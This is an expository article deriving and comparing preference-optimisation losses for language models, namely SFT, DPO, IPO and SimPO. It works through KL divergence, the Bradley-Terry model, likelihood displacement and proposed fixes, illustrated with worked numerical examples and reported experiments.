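# Preference-Optimisation Objectives for Language Models (DPO, IPO, SimPO) and Their Use in Iterated Self-Play

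## Likelihoods, preference pairs and fine-tuning

Preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. Training lowers a loss that falls as the model's score for the better response rises above its score for the worse one. The best-known such losses are DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) and SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization). Their inventors intended them for comparisons judged by a person or a separate model. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a DPO-like loss for self-play, in which the better response always comes from a fixed data set and the model itself writes the worse one. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

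Researchers disagree about what minimising such a loss does to a model, and whether the answer changes when the rejected response is the model's own and training repeats. Chen and colleagues prove that their objective reaches its global optimum only when the model's distribution matches that of the data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *SPACE* that a loss built only on the difference between two scores becomes constant once the two responses coincide, so every setting of the model's parameters then gives the same loss. They make the same objection to IPO and SimPO. Deciding who is right takes a little probability theory, and most of the later confusion comes from skipping it.

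### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a complete response is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $|y|$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The model is written $\pi$ for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions.

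Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the response is the three tokens "It is Paris". If the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum: −0.693 − 0.223 − 0.105 = −1.02. This sum is the *response log-likelihood*, and nearly every formula in this subject uses it in place of the raw probability. One practical reason, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, is that a product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store. In their example, a far simpler model gives the four-word sentence "I want English food" a probability of only 0.000031.

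No probability exceeds 1, so adding a token can never raise the log-likelihood. A full stop after "Paris", with probability 0.95, lowers it from −1.02 to −1.07. Over longer texts, length dominates the score. If every token had probability 0.5, a 20-token response would score about −14 and a 200-token response about −139, regardless of quality. *LBR* (2026) describes this effect in recommender systems that rank items by the log-likelihood of their titles. Longer titles tend to score lower, which could encourage providers to use unnaturally short ones.

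Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, correct for length by dividing a response's log-probability by its number of tokens, but length still affects the resulting average. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that token log-probabilities rise steadily from the beginning of a response to the end. A long response can therefore have a higher average per token than a short one, even when its sum is much lower.

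### Supervised fine-tuning and the divergence it minimises

The plainest way to make a model imitate good responses is to make those responses more probable. Supervised fine-tuning does this with a fixed set of prompts and good responses, the *human data*. (The name is loose. The expert behind such data is sometimes a stronger model, and in the main self-play experiments a chatbot wrote the responses.) The loss is the average negative log-likelihood:

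$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $p_{\text{data}}$ for the distribution that produced the good responses and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood: pick the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. For simple models it amounts to counting. If a word turns up 400 times in a million, its maximum-likelihood probability is 0.0004.

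To see what the loss does to the model as a whole, one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of $P$ from $Q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is how much more log-probability $P$ gives than $Q$ does, on average, to outcomes drawn from $P$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the arguments. With $P = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $Q = (0.5, 0.5)$, $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is 0.37 while $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|P)$ is 0.51.

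Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, spells out the link to fine-tuning. For any one prompt, the expected negative log-likelihood splits into two parts:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(p_{\text{data}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p_{\text{data}})$ measures how varied the data are and does not depend on the model. Lowering the loss therefore means lowering $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\|\pi_\theta)$, with the data distribution as the first argument. If the model is flexible enough and there is enough data, the loss is lowest when the model matches the data distribution.

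The order matters because the average runs over responses from the data. A response that is common in the data but nearly impossible under the model raises the loss sharply, so training pushes the model to cover everything the data contain. Bad responses never appear in the loss. They lose probability only because the total has to be 1, and the loss doesn't depend on which of them lose it. In practice, training also stops helping well before the loss reaches its ideal minimum. Chen and colleagues found that benchmark scores plateaued or even fell when they continued supervised fine-tuning of an already fine-tuned model on the same data.

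### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Comparison data includes bad responses as well as good ones. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$; the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose". *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline, while the rejected one recommends saying you were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

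Pairs like this can come from several sources. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) allows for both responses collected by people and responses generated by a model. In one set of experiments, Meng and colleagues had a model write five responses to each prompt and a separate ranking model score them. The highest-scoring response became $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring became $y_l$. Self-play needs no ranking model, because the data-set answer is always treated as preferred to the model's own. In an example from Chen and colleagues about how commuters travel in Southampton, the data-set answer states that it lacks access to current data and then names buses as the historical favourite, while the model's answer asserts that 55% of commuters drive.

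People don't judge consistently. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two studies in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. A model of preferences should therefore predict a probability of winning, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate chess players and sports teams. Each response has a hidden numerical quality, its reward $r(x,y)$. If responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ depends on the difference:

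$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With rewards of 2 and 1, the first response wins with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability. If all pairs were equally hard and annotators chose independently, an agreement rate of 72% would mean that each annotator picks the higher-reward response about 83% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.6.

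Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to a model of choice in which a person perceives each option's reward plus some random noise and picks the option with the larger total. If the noise is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the model gives exactly the function $\sigma$. The formula assumes that one number per response can account for every comparison, which may not hold for real preferences.

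### Reward with a penalty for drifting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that DPO was designed to simplify, combines these ideas. Practitioners start from a model after supervised fine-tuning, collect preference pairs, and fit a *reward model*, a network that outputs $r(x,y)$, by maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry. For each pair the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. They then train the language model to produce responses with high reward.

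Reward alone is a poor objective because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response, or divides it among the best responses if there is a tie. This collapse follows from the objective itself, so it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They concede that one may want only the best output for a task like translation, but argue that a full distribution is still useful there, for example to measure the model's uncertainty.

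The standard remedy is a charge for moving away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model against which one compares the trained model's likelihoods. Usually it is the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts. For each prompt the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

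with $\beta > 0$ setting the size of the charge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a second reason for it besides preserving variety: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which people judged it.

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over responses from $\pi$, so they fit under one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

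$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Call its sum over all responses $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

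$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ leaves $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Fan derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and notes that the objective is strictly concave, so this maximum is unique.

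To illustrate the effect of $\beta$, suppose there are only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, the reweighted values are 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to 2.15. Dividing each value by this sum gives the second row below.

| β | Response A (reference 0.6, reward 0) | Response B (reference 0.3, reward 1) | Response C (reference 0.1, reward 2) |
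|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

A large $\beta$ leaves the reference model nearly unchanged, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the model again collapses onto the best response. $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. This is a modest change for real responses, whose log-likelihoods run into the hundreds. Spread over 200 tokens, the same factor raises each token's probability by only about 5%.

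If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the optimal model does too, however high the reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal model, because $Z(x)$ and the numerator are multiplied by the same factor. The shift doesn't change Bradley-Terry probabilities either, so preference data can't determine the absolute level of reward, but the optimal model doesn't depend on it.

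Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. On their view the method owes its success to matching a target distribution, and the maximising of reward is incidental. The algebra bears them out this far: up to a constant and the factor $\beta$, the objective *is* a divergence from $\pi^*$. Its arguments stand in the opposite order from those in supervised fine-tuning, however. The trained model now comes first, so the average runs over the model's own responses and someone has to generate them during training. (Names for the two orders are unreliable; Zeng and colleagues at one point attach "forward" to both.)

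The solution is impractical to compute directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With the 128,000-token vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3, there are about $2 \times 10^{15}$ responses of just three tokens. There may also be no setting of the network's parameters that represents the target $\pi^*$. Practitioners have therefore approached it with reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which sample responses, score them and adjust the model a little at a time.

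## The gap between two responses and what DPO does with it

Rafailov and colleagues got around the sum $Z(x)$ by using the closed-form solution in the opposite direction. As it stands, the formula turns a reward into the best model for that reward. Solved for $r$, it turns a model into the reward for which that model is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

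The awkward term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt have the same $\beta \log Z(x)$. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it. Write $\omega$ for the probability of $y_w$ divided by that of $y_l$, with $\omega^*$ for this ratio under $\pi^*$ and $\omega_{\text{ref}}$ for the ratio under the reference model. Then

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big(\log \omega^* - \log \omega_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

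Bradley-Terry needs only this difference. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, each response has an *implicit reward* $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero for a response whose probability hasn't changed since the start of training and positive for one that has become more probable. The *gap* is $g = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$. Putting the gap inside $\sigma$ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the observed comparisons gives the DPO loss:

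$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x, y_w, y_l}\big[\log \sigma(g)\big]$$

DPO uses no separate reward model and does no sampling during training. Each pair needs four response log-likelihoods, two from the trained model and two from the frozen reference. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(g)$, or equivalently $\log(1+e^{-g})$.

Training starts from the reference model, so every gap starts at zero and every pair starts with a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. This includes pairs on which the reference model strongly favours the wrong response. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out what this means at the exact optimum. If a fraction $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$, the optimal ratio of the two responses' probabilities is

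$$\omega^* = \omega_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is $3^{10}$, about 59,000, or 11 units of log-likelihood. A rejected response that began 20 units ahead would still be 9 units ahead after exact optimisation. Actual training does worse than exact optimisation. On one set of comparisons, Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open chatbot, gave the preferred response the higher likelihood in 42% of pairs, or 54% after correction for length, whereas exact optimisation would typically have brought both figures to about 98% or 99%.

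The gradient shows how each pair contributes:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-g)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A step against this gradient pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with the same weight $\sigma(-g)$ on both. The weight is 0.88 when the gap is −2, 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, so pairs in the wrong order affect the update most and pairs with a large positive gap have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the language model could degenerate. The weight never reaches zero, though. If everyone prefers the same response, $\alpha = 1$ and the optimal ratio is infinite, so no finite gap minimises the loss.

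### Other functions of the same gap

DPO's logistic curve is one choice among many. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat each pair as a classification problem in which the sign of the gap predicts the winner. Simply counting wrong predictions gives a loss that jumps at zero and is flat elsewhere, which is useless for gradient descent. Statisticians have long replaced it with a convex curve, and each such curve $f$ gives a preference loss:

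$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(g)\big], \qquad f \text{ convex}, \quad f'(0) < 0$$

The condition on the slope ensures that the loss initially falls as the gap widens. The logistic curve gives DPO, the squared curve gives IPO, and the hinge gives SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) without the supervised term in its original version. SimPO also uses the logistic curve, but its gap needs no reference model. The last four columns below give $-f'(g)$, the strength of the push towards a wider gap. IPO is scaled here so that its target gap is 1.

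| Loss | $f(g)$ | Push at $g=0$ | at 0.5 | at 2 | at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-g})$ | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Squared (IPO) | $(g-1)^2$ | 2 | 1 | −2 | −8 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0, 1-g)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Once the gap exceeds the target, the squared loss reduces it, the hinge loss has no further effect, and the logistic loss keeps widening it, but more and more weakly.

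Near zero, where training begins, the logistic and squared losses are much harder to tell apart. The Taylor expansion of the logistic loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-g}) = \log 2 - \frac{g}{2} + \frac{g^2}{8} - \frac{g^4}{192} + \dots$$

If we drop the terms after the quadratic one and complete the square, we get $\tfrac{1}{8}(g-2)^2$ plus a constant. Early in training, DPO therefore behaves like a squared loss with a target gap of 2. At $g = 1$ the approximation gives 0.318 and the true loss is 0.313. At $g = 4$ the approximation gives 0.69 and the true loss is 0.02, because the parabola rises after $g = 2$ while the logistic loss keeps falling. Tang and colleagues derive the general version, in which $\beta\,|f''(0)/f'(0)|$ measures how strongly a loss restrains the model. The ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$ is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss, so DPO needs about twice the $\beta$ for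 the same restraint. The expansion fails for the hinge loss, which has a kink and no curvature at zero.

In their experiments, the choice of curve mattered less than the choice of $\beta$. They trained summarisation models with several losses and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. Every loss reached a similar best quality at a similar KL divergence from the starting model. The squared loss did best near $\beta = 1$, and most of the others did best nearer 10.

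### What a difference cannot fix

Adding the same number $c$ to both implicit rewards leaves every loss in this family unchanged:

$$f\big((\hat r_w + c) - (\hat r_l + c)\big) = f(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this *likelihood underdetermination*. Bradley-Terry rewards can be shifted in a similar way, which is harmless because the shift applies to every response to a prompt. Here it applies to only two of an enormous number of possible responses. Since a model's probabilities sum to 1, any probability taken from these two goes to responses that don't appear in the loss.

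Take a prompt with two labelled one-token responses and set $\beta = 1$. Models A and B below are two possible results of training.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | Gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 0.095 |
| Model B | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 2.30 | 0.095 |

In A the preferred response has doubled in probability. In B its probability has halved, but that of the rejected response has fallen by a factor of twenty, so the gap is $\log 0.5 - \log 0.05 = \log 10$, the same as in A. The loss is therefore the same for both models, although B gives an unlabelled response 84% of the time.

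For the same reason, the squared term in the Taylor expansion does only a limited amount to keep the policy close to the reference model. Tang and colleagues describe the term as regularisation towards the reference, smallest when the two models agree on the data, but it is just as small when both responses are a thousand times less likely under the policy than under the reference. If the comparisons covered every possible response, the probability ratios between the two models could be equal only if they were all 1, and the description would be exact. With two responses per prompt, the ratios can be equal at any value.

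In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure accuracy as how often training has moved the ratio of two responses' probabilities towards the one people prefer. They show that if the loss exceeds its minimum by $\varepsilon$, this accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ below the best achievable. An excess of 0.02 therefore allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points. The guarantee covers only the ratio, and they note that both responses may lose probability while the ratio improves.

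DPO predicts the log-odds between two responses as a difference of scores, so the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 for each pair, and a DPO model that fits both must predict 9 to 1, or 90%, for A over C. If the true figure is 80%, no assignment of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the preferences still rank A above B and B above C. A larger network doesn't help, because the restriction comes from using one score per response.

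### When the preferred response loses probability

Each update contains a term that raises the preferred response, so one might expect training to lead to something like model A. The trouble is that both terms act on the same parameters. Write $a$ for the gradient of the preferred response's log-likelihood and $b$ for that of the rejected one. As Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, work out, a small step of size $\eta$ on one pair changes the preferred log-likelihood by about

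$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-g)\,\big(\|a\|^2 - a \cdot b\big)$$

If $a \cdot b$ exceeds $\|a\|^2$, the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose the model has two parameters, with $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (2,1)$. A step along $a - b = (-1,-1)$ lowers the preferred log-likelihood by 1 unit and the rejected one by 3. Both responses become less likely, but the gap between them widens, as it always does for a small enough step on a single pair. Two answers to the same prompt often share much of their wording, so it is not unusual for their gradients to point in similar directions.

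Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual name for this fall, *likelihood displacement*, in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Earlier work had attributed it to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or the initial supervised fine-tuning. To test these explanations, they trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement and took a one-token answer. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", the probability that Llama-3-8B gave to "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Training the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and shifted probability towards "Yes". The fall also occurred without supervised fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO.

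In a more practical test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They attribute this to pairs whose two responses are too similar inside the model. To measure similarity, they add up the model's internal vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. This is the bracket above with its sign reversed and internal vectors in place of gradients.

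The size of the fall varies widely. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which GPT-2 Medium was trained for 1,000 passes over only 100 pairs. Mouiche and Bahi trained larger and newer models for five or six passes and measured the change on held-out pairs. All rows below use Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers.

| Model | Source | Change in preferred log-likelihood | Change in rejected log-likelihood |
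|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* | −61.1 | −178.0 |
| Pythia-410M | Mouiche and Bahi | −11.90 | −26.35 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Mouiche and Bahi | −6.24 | −10.45 |
| LLaMA-7B | Mouiche and Bahi | −0.06 | −0.88 |

A change of −11.90 in log-probability makes a response about 150,000 times less probable. In that run, the log-probability of unrelated responses fell further, by 27.55 on average, while that of the model's most confident outputs rose. LLaMA-7B barely changed, and on a second data set, UltraFeedback, its log-probability for preferred responses rose by 1.13.

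That increase is awkward for a claim that the fall is inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports the argument, which rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

If preferred responses follow the reference model's distribution, any change to the model's distribution lowers their average log-likelihood. Thorough supervised fine-tuning on those responses would make this assumption roughly true, because the model would already fit them as well as it could. Ordinary preference data may not satisfy it. Self-play data comes closer, because its preferred responses come from the kind of data used to train the starting model.

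A falling curve doesn't always mean displacement, either. In experiments with models that handle images and text, *ACPO* (2026) shows DPO's implicit reward for preferred responses rising and then falling to about +2, while the reward for rejected responses reaches −25. Because the preferred reward is still positive, the preferred responses ended up more likely than under the reference model.

### Putting the level back

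Razin and colleagues kept the loss unchanged and removed the training pairs whose two responses were most similar. This prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a supervised term for the preferred response. Most later fixes change the loss so that it depends on more than the difference between the two responses.

The most direct of these comes from Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. They trace displacement to the cancelled $Z(x)$ and add a penalty for changing the pair's combined probability:

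$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

The bars mark length-normalised probabilities, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. In the example above, the pair's total rises from 0.50 to 0.64 in model A and falls to 0.16 in model B. The penalty is $0.06\lambda$ for A and $1.30\lambda$ for B, so it breaks the tie in favour of A.

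On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this version of DPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot test with an AI judge, from 21.72% to 24.97%. This is a relative gain of 15%, although the figure in the abstract is above 20%. Ordinary DPO lowered the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 3.25 points, while the penalised version raised it by 3.04. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the score still fell with the penalty, but the drop was 0.98 points instead of 2.80.

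Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the rejected side once the rejected response is already improbable. Their loss replaces the gap with

$$\hat r(x,y_w) - q\,\hat r(x,y_l), \qquad q = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. Because $q$ is below 1, a common shift no longer cancels. Model A would have a loss of 0.38 and model B 1.08, worse than the 0.69 at the start. On Pythia-410M the change in preferred log-likelihood went from −11.90 to +1.17, and a variant that looks at the least likely tokens reached +1.30. The cost was a smaller separation between the responses, 8.5 to 8.9 units instead of 14.45.

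Ordinary IPO reached a separation of 8.48 in the same comparison, with a fall of only 0.95. IPO is as insensitive as DPO to a shift common to both responses, so much of DPO's fall seems to come from how far it widens the gap. It is less clear whether gating improves the answers. AI judges preferred the gated models in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%, but they used only 30 prompts, which gives a win rate a standard error of about nine points.

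Two other fixes address the fact that DPO's regularisation covers only labelled responses. Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a regulariser that doesn't, so the regulariser can also cover unlabelled responses. They group all of these into one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones, so including them adds negligible computation. On a Mistral-7B model, the pairwise version of their method scored 20.21% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.36% for DPO, and 29.02 on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 19.22 for DPO.

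Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss corresponds to a second problem, in which the divergence penalty counts only responses in the data. Each response's penalty is proportional to $t \log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This is lowest at $t = 1/e$, not at 1. So if some unseen response has at least as high a reward as the labelled ones, both labelled responses fall to about 37% of their old probability or less at the optimum. Replacing $t \log t$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$ moves the minimum to $t = 1$. The resulting loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

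The fall in the preferred response's likelihood may be a poor guide to quality. Im and colleagues found that a few tokens accounted for much of it. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, while the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10. A response can therefore become very unlikely as a whole even when the probabilities of most of its tokens have barely changed. Raising the preferred response's likelihood directly did not work reliably either. When they added a supervised term to DPO, Mistral gained 3.88 points on the benchmarks but did worse than plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama's length-corrected win rate fell to 4.12%, compared with 18.84% before any preference training. One possible reason is that the preferred answers in the data were worse than those Llama already wrote.

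## IPO and its fixed target for the gap

When all raters agree on a pair, no finite gap minimises the DPO loss. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace this to the function of the preference probability that DPO maximises. They propose a different function, and the resulting loss, IPO, sets a finite target for the gap.

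### Why unanimous labels cancel the KL penalty

Under Bradley-Terry, a preference probability $q$ corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(q/(1-q))$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. Raising $q$ from 50% to 75% adds 1.1 to the difference, and so does raising it from 99% to about 99.7%. At $q = 1$ the difference is infinite and outweighs any finite penalty for diverging from the reference model. The optimal model therefore gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

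Small samples of preferences are often unanimous even when the underlying preferences are not. Suppose people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ 80% of the time and a data set contains three comparisons of the two. The chance that $y_1$ wins all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. If it does, the total DPO loss is $3\log(1+e^{-g})$, which has no minimum. Raising $\beta$ only reduces how far the model must move to reach a given gap. Starting from equal probabilities, a gap of 5 puts $y_1$ at 99.3% when $\beta = 1$ and at 62% when $\beta = 10$, but in both cases the loss keeps falling as $y_1$ approaches 100%. If $y_1$ wins only two of the three comparisons, the loss is lowest at $g = \log 2$, and $\beta$ does limit how far the model moves. The optimal probability of $y_1$ is 67% for $\beta = 1$ and 52% for $\beta = 10$.

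Most preference data resemble the unanimous case. According to Chen, Malladi and colleagues, the vast majority of data sets either use a single rater or publish only the combined verdict. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, with one label per pair, the exact minimiser of the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference model. Chen and colleagues would partly blame the data, because one person's vote is a poor estimate of a preference probability. Their remedy would be a better estimate, for example from more votes.

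Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model has the same problem of infinite rewards in principle. Azar and colleagues suggest that it suffers less than DPO, which trains no separate reward model, because practitioners regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and outputs finite rewards.

However, trained DPO models don't usually collapse onto a single response. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute this to early stopping, weight decay and other limits on training. With these limits, the model may no longer solve the KL-penalised problem from which DPO was derived. In a simulation with three responses, they trained one policy with DPO and another on the KL-penalised objective with the correct reward. The two policies matched without a weight penalty, but adding the same penalty to both made them diverge, and a larger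 penalty made them diverge further.

### A bounded reward

Azar and colleagues write a general objective in which the choice of function is explicit:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p(y \succ y')$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the comparisons, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. The constant $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, as $\beta$ did before. These definitions apply to one prompt at a time, so the notation omits $x$.

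The choice $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$ gives DPO. If Bradley-Terry holds, the average of $\Psi$ over opponents is $r(y)$ minus the average reward of a response from $\mu$. That average reward is the same for every $y$, so the objective reduces to the usual problem of maximising reward with a KL penalty.

IPO takes its name from the identity function, $\Psi(q) = q$. The reward for a response is then $p(y \succ \mu)$, the probability that it beats a random response from $\mu$. The closed-form solution from the first section applies to this reward as to any other:

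$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y \succ \mu)}{\tau}\right)$$

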